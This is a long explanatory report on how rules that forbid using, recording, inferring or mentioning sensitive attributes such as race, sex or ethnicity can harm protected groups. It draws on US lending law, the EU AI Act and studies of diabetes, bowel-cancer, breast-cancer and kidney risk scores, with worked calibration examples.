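# When rules against using or discussing sensitive attributes harm the people they are meant to protect

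## Rules that forbid using, recording or mentioning a sensitive attribute

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a calculator, built from US health survey data, that estimates diabetes risk from age and body mass index but not ethnicity. It would put a slim 30-year-old Asian American's risk at about 1.15%. Testing is generally worthwhile above 1.5%, so this patient would go untested. But close to 2% of Asian Americans with that score have diabetes, and a version of the calculator that included ethnicity would recommend the test.

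A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as ethnicity, race, sex, religion, disability or sexual orientation, that law or custom protects from unfair use. Many laws, professional guidelines and company policies go further and forbid a decision-maker or an AI system to use the attribute at all, or to record, infer or mention it. These rules, called silence rules here, are usually meant to prevent discrimination, but in some settings they withhold help from the people they were supposed to benefit.

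The diabetes calculator is a research model, but real guidance takes a similar approach. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on disease prevention, recommended diabetes testing for overweight adults aged 35 to 70, using the same body mass index cut-off for every ethnicity. Scientific American's *Diabetes Screening Standards in the U.S. Miss the Disease in Many People* reported that among the lowest-risk people who qualify for testing, Hispanic Americans are about twice as likely as white Americans to have diabetic blood sugar levels, and Black and Asian Americans are more likely still.

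### Four kinds of silence rule

American lending law contains several different silence rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules for applying it. One of these rules bans the use of certain attributes. According to the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of a manual for bank examiners, a lender "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. Nor may a lender consider an applicant's refusal to state one of these attributes. The rule on age is looser and lets a statistically sound scoring system use it, provided that elderly applicants never lose points for their age.

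A decision is attribute-blind if the person or system making it has no access to the attribute at the time, and attribute-aware if the attribute is available. An organization can make attribute-blind decisions and still keep a full record of the attribute. Regulation B requires lenders to record the race and sex of people who apply for home loans, so that enforcement agencies can look for discrimination, but forbids lenders to weigh either one.

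For a car loan or a credit card, by contrast, Regulation B generally bars the lender from asking about or recording the applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. There are a few exceptions. The form may include an optional choice of Ms., Miss, Mr. or Mrs., and, more importantly, a lender may collect the data to test its own compliance. European data protection law also restricts recording. It prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and other "special categories", with exceptions. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that since July 2026 these exceptions have covered developers and users of any AI system, and no longer only of those the law classes as high-risk, where processing such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

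A ban on recording a sensitive attribute does little to stop software from inferring it from a face or voice. Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use people's biometric data to sort them by race, religion or philosophy, politics, sexual orientation, sex life or membership of a trade union. This ban and the Act's other prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's examples. The ban covers a system that claims to tell a person's race from their voice, and one that guesses political leanings from uploaded photographs and sends matching political messages. It does not cover sorting people by eye colour. It also does not cover labelling a lawfully acquired set of images, which developers may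 need to do to keep a recruitment algorithm from disadvantaging an ethnic group.

The last kind of rule bans mentioning the attribute. In a narrow example, Regulation B bars lenders from asking about birth control, plans to have children or the ability to bear them, though they may ask how many dependants an applicant has and how old they are. This is close to a ban on recording, since lenders would get the information by asking, but it applies to the question itself, whether or not anyone writes down the answer. In AI systems, the equivalent is an instruction to a chat assistant to avoid discussing religion or race, or a filter that removes any text containing certain words. These rules can apply even when nobody is making a decision about anyone, such as when a user wants to know something about their own group.

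### Scores, thresholds and proxies

Many of the decisions at issue use a risk score, an estimated probability that something will happen to a person, such as a 5% chance that a borrower will fail to repay. (In the diabetes case, the score is the probability that the person already has the disease, but the arithmetic is the same.) The decision-maker compares the score with a threshold, the cut-off at which the decision changes. A bank, for example, might refuse everyone above 8%. A threshold can be calculated by weighing the benefits of a decision against its drawbacks. Suppose the money and time spent on a test are worth 1 unit, and finding a case of diabetes is worth *r* units. Testing someone with risk *p* then brings an expected gain of *pr* − 1, which is positive only if *p* is above 1/*r*. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues,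 2023) sets *r* at 70, which puts the threshold at about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% in the medical guidance.

All this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that among people with a score of *p*, a share *p* have the outcome. Scores can be calibrated overall but not within a group. Among all the people whom an ethnicity-blind model scored at 1%, about 1% had diabetes, but among the Asian Americans with that score, about 2% did.

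A proxy is a permitted piece of information that partly reveals a sensitive attribute, as a postcode often reveals ethnicity. Some proxies can be harder to spot. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, imagine a company that discovers that 90% of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. The company could then turn those people away without mentioning skin colour anywhere in its system. A ban on using a sensitive attribute is therefore easy to evade unless it also covers proxies, but covering them may exclude a lot of ordinary information.

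US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a bank demands a larger deposit from women than from men. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a bank might refuse all small mortgages, for no good business reason, and so shut out most buyers in Black neighbourhoods. Xiang points out in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that most techniques for correcting a biased algorithm need the protected attribute or a proxy for it, so a developer who tries to reduce a disparate impact risks an accusation of disparate treatment. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page for *12 CFR Part 1002* (Regulation B, which covers lending), an April 2026 rule removed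 the regulation's test for discriminatory effects and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

### Why people adopt silence rules

The case for these rules begins with what institutions did when they had the information. In the 1980s an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to sift applications. His stated aim was to make selection more consistent, so he studied several years of the selectors' decisions and adjusted the program until it reproduced them. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that, to get the match, he had to give negative weights to being female and to being non-white. The program then rejected a disproportionate number of women and non-white applicants, and the Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's watchdog on race discrimination, found that the school had broken the law.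 Copying past decisions with access to these attributes was enough to produce discrimination, and a ban on using them would have removed those two weights. People with that kind of history would need a lot of trust to accept a promise that the attribute will be used only for their good.

Using a sensitive attribute can also create stigma, even when every individual decision is correct. A medical formula that includes race may lead doctors and patients to believe that races differ by nature, and may deepen the distrust that many minority patients already feel towards medicine. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concede this point, although they are generally critical of blindness to such attributes. Several US hospitals have stopped adjusting estimates of kidney function for race, partly because of this concern. A study of predictive accuracy will not detect stigma or distrust, because these harms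 fall outside the decision itself.

Another reason for these rules is fear of misuse. The US Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B before the bureau took it over, explained that it banned recording because lenders who cannot ask about race are less likely to take it into account unlawfully. The Board proposed lifting the ban in 1995 and again in 1999, and the second proposal drew more than 600 comments on this question alone. The Department of Justice and most of the federal financial regulators wanted the ban lifted because data on race would help them catch discrimination. Many lenders wanted to keep it, some because they worried about litigation and cost. Some consumers objected that collecting such data would intrude on their privacy. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) kept the ban because lenders free to collect the data for any purpose might do so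 selectively or use it to discriminate. It added the exception for self-testing, which requires a lender to keep the data apart from the loan files and away from the people who decide on loans. The fear of misuse is stronger with inference, since software can deduce a person's religion or sexuality without that person knowing.

Silence rules are also easy to check. An inspector can read a list of inputs and see whether race is on it. To judge outcomes, the inspector would need data on group membership, a method of comparison and a view about which differences are justified. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed relying on a check of inputs in disparate-impact cases. A landlord or lender could have defended an algorithm by showing that its inputs included no close substitutes for a protected attribute and that it predicted something legitimate. The department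 dropped the provision from the final rule in 2020. Xiang made the strong objection that removing the attribute and its close proxies does little to ensure that an algorithm is unbiased, so the inspector would be certifying the algorithm as fair after checking only that it didn't use them.

These four reasons are practical, and evidence can count for or against them. None of them depends on the moral claim that judging people by a group they did not choose is wrong in itself.

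### What counts as harm

A silence rule harms a protected group if the group ends up worse off under it than under a feasible rule that allowed the attribute. An alternative is feasible if somebody could run it with the data, methods and money available, even if it is currently illegal. If feasible alternatives had to be legal, every ban would rule out its own alternatives and none could count as harmful.

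Whether a group is "worse off" depends on everything that happens to it, including the stigma and misuse that silence rules are meant to prevent. If putting ethnicity into the diabetes calculator drove enough Asian patients away from their doctors, the blind calculator would be better for them. Coots and colleagues compared blind and aware calculators group by group and found that the aware one helped Asian patients most and Black and Hispanic patients hardly at all. The gains were real but modest, and the researchers accept that a harm such as lost trust in medicine could outweigh them. The comparison should be made for each protected group rather than for "minorities" as a whole, because the same rule can harm one group and leave another unaffected.

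This report judges harm by the effect on the protected group, not by the total benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and face arrest. Black residents lived further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximize court appearances produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduced the extra appearances to 710. If rides are the benefit that matters, the rule that ignores race and maximizes appearances harms Black residents by this standard, even though it gets more people to court. Whether that harm is acceptable is a separate question, but only 19% of the 144 Americans the researchers polled chose the allocation with the most appearances.

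A gap between groups is sometimes good evidence of harm. If a speech recognition system makes twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white ones, something is wrong with it, since there is no obvious reason why one group's speech should be harder to transcribe. A gap in who qualifies for a medical test is harder to interpret, because the groups' underlying risks of disease differ. With an accurate, ethnicity-aware calculator and one threshold for everybody, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients in the survey data would qualify for a diabetes test. To equalise those rates, doctors would have to test white patients with a risk as low as about 1%, many of whom would lose more than they gained, and turn away Asian patients with a risk below about 2.5%, many of whom need the test.

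A gap between groups can also shrink while people are harmed. Subtracting the blind calculator's mistakes from those figures suggests it would send roughly 79% of Asian patients and 85% of white patients for testing. The gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 6, but both groups would get worse advice.

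## How leaving out an attribute makes predictions wrong for a group

The diabetes calculator is wrong for Asian patients because it averages risk across ethnic groups, and the same problem affects any risk score that leaves out an attribute that helps predict the outcome. People who share the same permitted information, such as being 30 years old with a body mass index of 21.5, belong to several ethnic groups, which may have different rates of diabetes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defines a blind rule as one that gives the same decision to any two people whose permitted information is the same. A blind score must therefore give all of these people the same number, and the most accurate single number is their average risk.

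In symbols, let *x* be the permitted information and *g* a group. (The letter *r* now stands for risk, and no longer for the value of finding a case.) Write *r*(*x*, *g*) for the true risk of people in group *g* with information *x*, and *P*(*g* | *x*) for that group's share of everyone with information *x*. The best blind score is then

*r*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*g* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *g*),

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The error for group *g* is *r*(*x*, *g*) − *r*(*x*). If this is positive, the score understates the group's risk.

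Suppose that, among people with some particular *x*, group A has a 2% risk of a disease and group B has a 1% risk. Group A makes up 20% of these people and group B the other 80%, so the blind score is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.2%. If doctors test everyone above 1.5%, they will test nobody here. That is right for group B, but group A's risk is above the threshold. Out of 10,000 such people, 2,000 belong to group A and 40 of those have the disease. With an aware score, doctors would test all 2,000 and find the 40 cases.

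A check of overall calibration would not reveal the problem, because 120 of the 10,000 people have the disease, which matches the score of 1.2%. The score is 0.8 percentage points too low for 2,000 people and 0.2 points too high for 8,000, so the errors cancel. With two groups, each group's error equals the difference in risk multiplied by the *other* group's share, so the smaller group always has the larger error. Group A goes untested whenever it makes up less than half of the people with that *x*. If it made up 80%, the score would be 1.8%, and everyone in group B would get a test they didn't need.

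Whether the error hurts a group depends on what the score is used for. A score that leaves out an attribute understates the risk of groups above the average and overstates the risk of groups below it. When a high score leads to help, such as a medical test, the higher-risk group gets too little of it. When a high score leads to a penalty, the higher-risk group is treated too leniently and the lower-risk group too harshly, as women are when courts use sex-blind scores to predict reoffending. A rule against using the attribute can therefore harm a group in one setting and protect it in another.

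Leaving out an attribute can make predictions less accurate even if the attribute doesn't cause the outcome. Some critics of using race in medical scores object that race is a social category, or that nobody has established a causal link between race and the disease. The economist Charles Manski replies in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that, for prediction, a race classification is "simply a covariate", one more piece of information alongside age or weight. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) restates the argument that a predictor only has to be statistically associated with the outcome to be useful. I think this refutes the objection as far as accuracy is concerned, but it doesn't address the worry about stigma.

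### The diabetes study

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. They pooled the four rounds from 2011 to 2018 and kept about 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 who were not pregnant and had a body mass index between 18.5 and 50. They compared the share of each group that actually had diabetes with the scores from the blind calculator and from a version that added race and ethnicity.

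The blind model understated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overstated the risk of white patients. As a result, the 30-year-old Asian patient from the start of this report misses a useful test. A 40-year-old white patient with a body mass index of 20.5 gets a blind score of 1.9%, above the 1.5% threshold for testing, but only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes, so the downsides of the test would probably outweigh its benefits for this patient. Across the whole sample, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get a test whose expected downsides outweigh its benefits. Using the same survey, Coots and colleagues estimate that about a million Asian American adults have a blind score of 1%, which implies 10,000 cases of diabetes among them. The real number is about 20,000.

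The study depends on a good measure of who has diabetes. The survey offered everyone a blood test, so the researchers could count people whom no doctor had diagnosed. When they trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, its scores were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model included ethnicity. One likely reason is that these patients have less access to doctors and so fewer chances of a diagnosis. Adding a sensitive attribute corrects the error from averaging across groups, but it can't correct for outcomes that the data record less completely for some groups.

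### Why other information repairs only part of the error

A model that doesn't use the attribute might predict just as well if it has enough other information. That information can reveal which group a person probably belongs to, or it can capture whatever makes the groups differ, so that the attribute adds nothing.

The first way works through the weights *P*(*g* | *x*). Suppose the 10,000 people in the invented example live in two districts, and that district helps predict their health only because it helps predict their group. The first district has 2,000 people, 60% of them in group A. The second has 8,000, 10% of them in group A. A model that includes the district gives everyone in the first a score of 1.6% and everyone in the second a score of 1.1%. Doctors now test everyone in the first district, including 1,200 members of group A. This is an improvement, but they still miss the 800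 members of group A in the second district and needlessly test 800 members of group B in the first. Only a proxy that identified everyone's group perfectly would remove the error, and a model with such a proxy would in effect be using the group itself.

In the diabetes data, the blind scores remained miscalibrated by ethnicity even after Coots and colleagues added sex, height, weight, waist size, greatest past weight, diabetes in the close family, depression, income, health insurance and whether the patient could reliably afford food.

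Lung function gives a more hopeful example of the second way, because body measurements can replace much of what race adds to the predictions. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) measured how much adding race improved predictions of lung capacity for Black people in NHANES. With height already in the model, race cut the average error by 29.5%. The gain from race fell to 20.5% once the model also included sitting height, which reflects the length of the trunk, and to 0.9% with waist circumference as well. Adding immigration status raised it again to 10.7%. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, the gain started at 47.4% and was still 24.8% with all of these measurements included.

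Sometimes a model needs the attribute to interpret its other inputs. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan built an artificial set of job applicants in which women had less experience than equally suitable men. A model given each applicant's gender learned to mark men down slightly to compensate for their longer experience. Women made up about 34% of the applicants and 27% of those it selected. When the researchers removed gender from the data, women's share of those selected fell to 17%, and the model's accuracy dropped from 77% to 74%. Experience alone predicted an applicant's gender with 66% accuracy, so the model still had a proxy for gender but could no longer adjust for the difference in experience. Because the data were invented to illustrate the problem, they show that it can happen but not how often it does.

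Leaving out ordinary information can produce the same kind of error. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores could be calibrated for every racial group and still lead it to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier neighbourhoods. Even *r*(*x*, *g*) is an average over people who differ in ways the data don't show. Adding a sensitive attribute makes the average more specific, but better information about each person may do more.

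A developer who has no data on a sensitive attribute might guess it from proxies and then adjust the model until it is fair to the guessed groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which such a model is unfair to the real groups. Earlier studies found that this approach can work when the guesses meet certain conditions.

### What the error costs

A badly miscalibrated score may do little harm. It leads to a wrong decision only if the threshold lies between the score and the person's true risk. If the threshold is set where the benefits of a test equal its burdens, people whose true risk is close to it gain or lose little from being tested. In the invented example, a threshold of 1.5% implies that the benefit of finding a case is about 67 times the burden of a test. A member of group A with a 2% risk who goes untested therefore loses 0.02 × 67 − 1, or about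 a third of the burden of a test.

Coots and colleagues applied this reasoning to the diabetes data and found that including ethnicity changes the recommendation for 16% of Asian patients, 7% of white patients, 4% of Hispanic patients and 3% of Black patients. The first two figures differ slightly from those of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues. If a test costs $100 in money and time, the model that includes ethnicity is worth about $1.50 per person on average. It is worth $7.77 to Asian patients, $1.60 to white patients, and about five cents to Hispanic and Black patients. The gain for each Asian patient whose recommendation changes is roughly $49 ($7.77 divided by 16%), about half the cost of a test.

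The pattern holds beyond diabetes. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) used the formula above to make race-blind versions of established race-aware calculators for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. For lung cancer, they ran the calculator four times for each person, changing only the race, and averaged the four results, weighting each by that group's share among similar people. The blind scores were badly miscalibrated for some groups, but both versions gave the same advice to 98% of people about heart disease, 97% about breast cancer and 95% about lung cancer.

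One unit of gain equals one sick person correctly treated or screened. Per 10,000 people, including race added 2.0 units for heart disease (to a baseline of 388), 0.49 for breast cancer (to 11) and 1.76 for lung cancer (to 158). No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 from including race in any of the three calculators. Some of the gains came from avoiding unnecessary care. For instance, the scores that left out race overstated Asian patients' risk of breast cancer.

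These estimates assume that the race-aware calculators were right. The researchers note that a model trained from scratch without race, but with other information correlated with it, might do better than their averaged versions. They also warn that if a recorded difference in disease comes from differences in diagnosis, adding race could make the bias worse. Small average gains can still add up to a lot over a whole population.

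The argument also fails when tests or treatments are scarce. Suppose the health system could test only the riskiest half of Americans for diabetes. The threshold for testing would rise to about 6%, although a test would still be worthwhile for anyone above 1.5%. A patient with a true risk of 8% and a blind score of 5% would miss a test worth several times its cost. Coots and colleagues found that the gain to minority patients from using ethnicity would be about ten times as large in this case. They found a similar effect for heart disease. If only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, including race would bring Black patients about 80 extra units per 10,000, on top of 533. So blindness in medicine does much more harm when scores are used to ration care than when they guide a patient's own choice about a test.

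### When blindness narrows a gap at little cost

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) most directly challenges the case against leaving out sensitive attributes. It compares models trained with and without a sensitive attribute. Two large US census datasets were used to predict income above $50,000 or employment, with sex and race as the sensitive attributes. A third dataset covered about 69,000 Swiss jobseekers, with gender and citizenship as the attributes. Leaving out the attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes raised it slightly. It also shrank the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions by 15% to 80%.

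Part of the explanation is how logistic regression, a simple and very widely used type of model, handles probabilities. It converts them to a different scale, adds a fixed amount for each attribute, and converts back. An amount that raises a 90% chance to 95% would raise a 50% chance to 68%. A modest difference between groups can therefore become a large one at a 50% threshold, where it changes the most decisions. In New York census data, a model that used education and sex required roughly a master's degree to predict a high income for a woman, but only an associate's degree (usually two years of college) for a man. It predicted a high income for 48% of men and 21% of women. A model that used education alone did so for 39% of men and 45% of women, and was almost as accurate (69.9% compared with 70.0%).

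When a score leaves out an attribute, it helps to check the direction of the error for a group before its size. Women in these data earn high incomes less often than men with the same education, so a score that leaves out sex overstates their chances, which works in their favour if a high score brings a benefit. A high score also brings a benefit in the diabetes case, but one that leaves out race understates Asian patients' risk, so the error works against them.

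Höltgen and Oliver also tested a more practical case, based on a planned Austrian system that would have denied job training to people with very poor prospects of finding work. The Austrian model gave women lower scores and put 5% of women and 3% of men in the excluded group. Using the Swiss records, the researchers excluded anyone whose predicted chance of working at least six of the next 24 months was below 25%. With gender included, their more flexible model excluded 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men. Without gender, it excluded 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men, and ranked jobseekers almost as well. Leaving out gender therefore kept training open to more women. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the predictions whether this helped those women, because that depends on whether the training works for people with poor prospects.

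I find these results convincing for the settings they cover, but accuracy is a poor guide to harm when one mistake is much worse than the other. At a 50% threshold, false positives and false negatives count equally. In diabetes testing, missing a case is about 70 times as bad as an unnecessary test. About one American in ten has type 2 diabetes, so a model that predicted diabetes for nobody would be about 90% accurate and medically useless. Höltgen and Oliver themselves caution against leaving out attributes by default, say that in health the harms of doing so may outweigh the benefits, and recommend trying both kinds of model.

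### Using the attribute in training but not in decisions

Some developers compromise by using the attribute during training, to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, but not giving it to the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines this approach. If the permitted information reveals the attribute completely, a sufficiently powerful model can reconstruct it and still treat the groups differently. If the information reveals it only partly, which is far more common, the model favors people for resembling the disadvantaged group.

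A simple demonstration uses 2,000 invented job candidates. The women have five years of experience on average and the men eleven, past employers hired on experience alone, and women tend to have longer hair. A standard method that used gender during training, but not when making predictions, nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. Several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old system, while some long-haired men with little experience gained them.

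The problem in the hair-length example also appeared in data from real applicants. Lipton and colleagues took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other information in the data was only weakly related to an applicant's gender. After the training-only correction, 43 applicants in the test data lost their places, including five women whose applications looked more like men's. A follow-up, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), describes how such a correction would discourage women from entering male-dominated fields. It favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those in male-dominated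 fields such as machine learning, including the women.

Lipton and colleagues prefer to use the attribute openly and set a separate threshold for each group. They prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, no training-only method can be more accurate, because separate thresholds pick the strongest candidates within each group. Any other way of reaching the same rates must pass over a stronger candidate for a weaker one in the same group. In the admissions data, the training-only method could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's, from 71.4% without any correction. Separate thresholds made the two rates almost equal and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded decisions, which may themselves be prejudiced. Separate thresholds are also the kind of open different treatment that training-only methods are meant to avoid.

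*Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) generalises the point by examining what happens to each group when a decision-maker adopts the most accurate rule that keeps a gap between groups below some limit. The gap might be in selection rates, the share of qualified people selected, or the share of unqualified people selected. If the rule can use the attribute, the threshold always falls for the disadvantaged group and rises for the advantaged one, so the disadvantaged group's rate never goes down. However, the extra people selected are less likely to be qualified. In lending, some of them will default and damage their credit records.

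If the rule is blind, there is no such guarantee. The threshold varies with how much a person's information resembles one group or the other, and both groups include what Yang and colleagues call masked candidates, people who look like members of the other group. Suppose a bank lends to 50 out of 100 men and 30 out of 100 women, and that 20 of those men and 5 of those women share the same borderline, typically male profile. If the bank refuses everyone with that profile, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, but five women lose their loans and nobody gains one. This is called levelling down, and it happens when rejecting borderline people who look like the advantaged group is the way to narrow the gap that loses the least accuracy. When accepting borderline people who look like the disadvantaged group loses less accuracy, both groups gain instead.

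The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the population, so sampling error and software faults can't explain the harm. It doesn't establish how often real populations meet the conditions for levelling down. An organization can check its own case by counting how many people from each group it accepts with and without the constraint, if it has a record of each person's group.

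## Removing race from medical risk scores

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a health policy brief, reports that more and more institutions and medical specialties are moving away from tools that take race into account. The effects vary widely by tool. Removing race from the US kidney equation, and compensating patients for past delays, led to more transplants for Black patients, but removing it from some cancer scores would leave more Black patients without a useful test.

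### Predicting whether bowel cancer will return

After surgeons remove a bowel tumour, doctors use scans and follow-up visits to check whether the cancer has come back. A risk score can help them decide which patients to monitor most closely, so a high score leads to more care. Khor, Haupt and colleagues built such scores for *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), using the records of 4,230 people who had surgery between 2008 and 2013. All were patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health insurer that runs its own hospitals. Within three years the cancer had returned in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of white patients.

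The researchers compared four models that used the same medical information, such as the stage of the cancer. The race-neutral model left out race and ethnicity. The race-sensitive model added them and let their effect vary with the stage. The interaction model let race change the weight of every other input. The race-stratified model was a separate model for each group.

The race-neutral model was almost perfectly calibrated overall but not for Black patients. It underestimated the risk of high-risk Black patients and overestimated the risk of low-risk ones. The calibration slope, the usual measure of this error, should be 1. It was 1.51 for Black patients, and adding race brought it down to 1.09. The two more elaborate models were worse calibrated overall, probably because some groups, such as the 490 Asian and Pacific Islander patients, were too small to support so many separate effects.

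Khor and colleagues then assumed that doctors would closely monitor everyone with a risk above 5%. The table gives the false-negative rate, which is the share of patients with recurrent cancer whom the model had put below that threshold.

| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-neutral | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Race-sensitive | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
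| Interaction | 8.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| Race-stratified | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |

Adding race hardly changed the overall rate, which was 7.2% without it and 7.3% with it, but it did change whose cancers the model missed. In this group of patients, the race-sensitive model would miss roughly ten more recurrences among white patients and ten fewer among everyone else. Black patients would account for only about one of the ten fewer misses.

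The race-sensitive model also produced more false alarms for minority patients. To catch that one extra recurrence, it would send about 47 more Black patients for monitoring they didn't need. A 5% threshold implies that missing a recurrence is 19 times as bad as monitoring someone unnecessarily, so the extra false alarms outweigh the benefit. Khor and colleagues' measure of net benefit, which weighs the two mistakes this way, was slightly higher for Black patients when the model left out race (72.5% of the maximum, compared with 70.9%). For Hispanic and Asian patients, it was slightly higher when the model included race. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everybody would have been better than using any of the four models.

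The study is often cited as evidence that leaving out race harms minority patients. It supports that claim for calibration and, more weakly, for missed cancers. But its numbers are small, and for Black patients it doesn't show that the race-neutral model would have led to worse care.

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* tested a score used to decide how often women should have breast screening and found a similar shift between groups. With race included, the model identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, and fewer of the Asian and white women who did. Including race also gave the best calibration for every group.

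### When records are less reliable for one group

A score might need race because the same entry in a medical record can mean different things for different groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this problem using family history of bowel cancer. Having a parent or sibling with the disease raises a person's risk. But some patients don't know their family's history and some doctors don't ask, so a record may show no family history for someone who has one. Earlier studies found that family history of cancer is better known and better documented among white patients.

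An invented example shows how this misleads a model. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have an affected relative and a 3% risk of cancer, and the other 9,000 have a 1.5% risk. Group A's records are perfect, so people marked "yes" have a 3% risk and people marked "no" have a 1.5% risk. Group B's records miss half of the people with an affected relative and wrongly mark 500 people without one as "yes". In group B, people marked "yes" have an average risk of only 2.25%, and those marked "no" have an average risk of nearly 1.6%.

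A race-blind model would score a "yes" at about 2.6% and a "no" at about 1.5%, whichever group the person belonged to. For group B, the "yes" score is too high and the "no" score is slightly too low. Nine out of ten members of group B have a "no" in their records, so the model slightly understates the risk for most of the group. A model that includes group membership can learn the risk associated with each answer in each group.

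Zink and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of them recruited at community health centres in the southeastern United States. About 69% were Black and the rest were white. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of bowel cancer (5.9%, compared with 8.4% of white participants) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% compared with 4.4%). Yet they developed the disease more often. A reported family history multiplied the odds of developing bowel cancer within ten years by 1.74 among white participants and by 0.98 among Black participants, so it had almost no predictive value for Black participants.

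The researchers built one model without race and another that included race and allowed the weight given to family history to differ by race. The model without race multiplied everyone's odds by 1.26 for a reported family history, which was too little for white participants and too much for Black participants. The model with race multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants. It also gave Black participants with no known family history 1.38 times the odds of similar white participants.

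These changes affected who counted as high-risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the riskier half under the blind model and 74.4% under the model with race. If doctors used the score to choose whom to screen, leaving out race would mean less screening for Black patients. But including race improved accuracy only slightly. If one person who developed cancer and one who didn't are picked at random, the blind model gives the higher score to the person who developed cancer 60.6% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the model with race.

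Missing entries alone can't explain such a large difference in the value of family history. If group B's records in the example left out some affected relatives but never listed one by mistake, a "yes" would still mean a 3% risk and would be almost as informative as in group A. A "yes" would lose all its value only if many of the positive answers were also wrong or there were some other cause. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of misreporting may be involved. They also attribute Black participants' higher odds partly to worse access to screening and care. Their main result held when they added education, income and health insurance to the model, and when they treated "don't know" in different ways.

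So the race term partly makes up for poor records of family history, and better records could make it unnecessary. Zink told Madhusoodanan in *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* that a race adjustment might not be needed for a patient who is certain of their family history, or in a dataset known to record it well.

### The kidney equation

The race term in the kidney equation made it harder for Black patients to get help. Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a high level suggests the kidneys are failing. Laboratories use the creatinine level in the equation to estimate the glomerular filtration rate, which is how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. A lower estimate means worse kidney function.

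In 1999, researchers modified the equation to adjust Black patients' results. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), they relied on an old, false theory about creatinine and on studies with few Black patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes the theory as a conjecture that Black Americans had more muscle, and therefore more creatinine, than white Americans with equally healthy kidneys. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that two widely used versions of the equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159 and 1.21.

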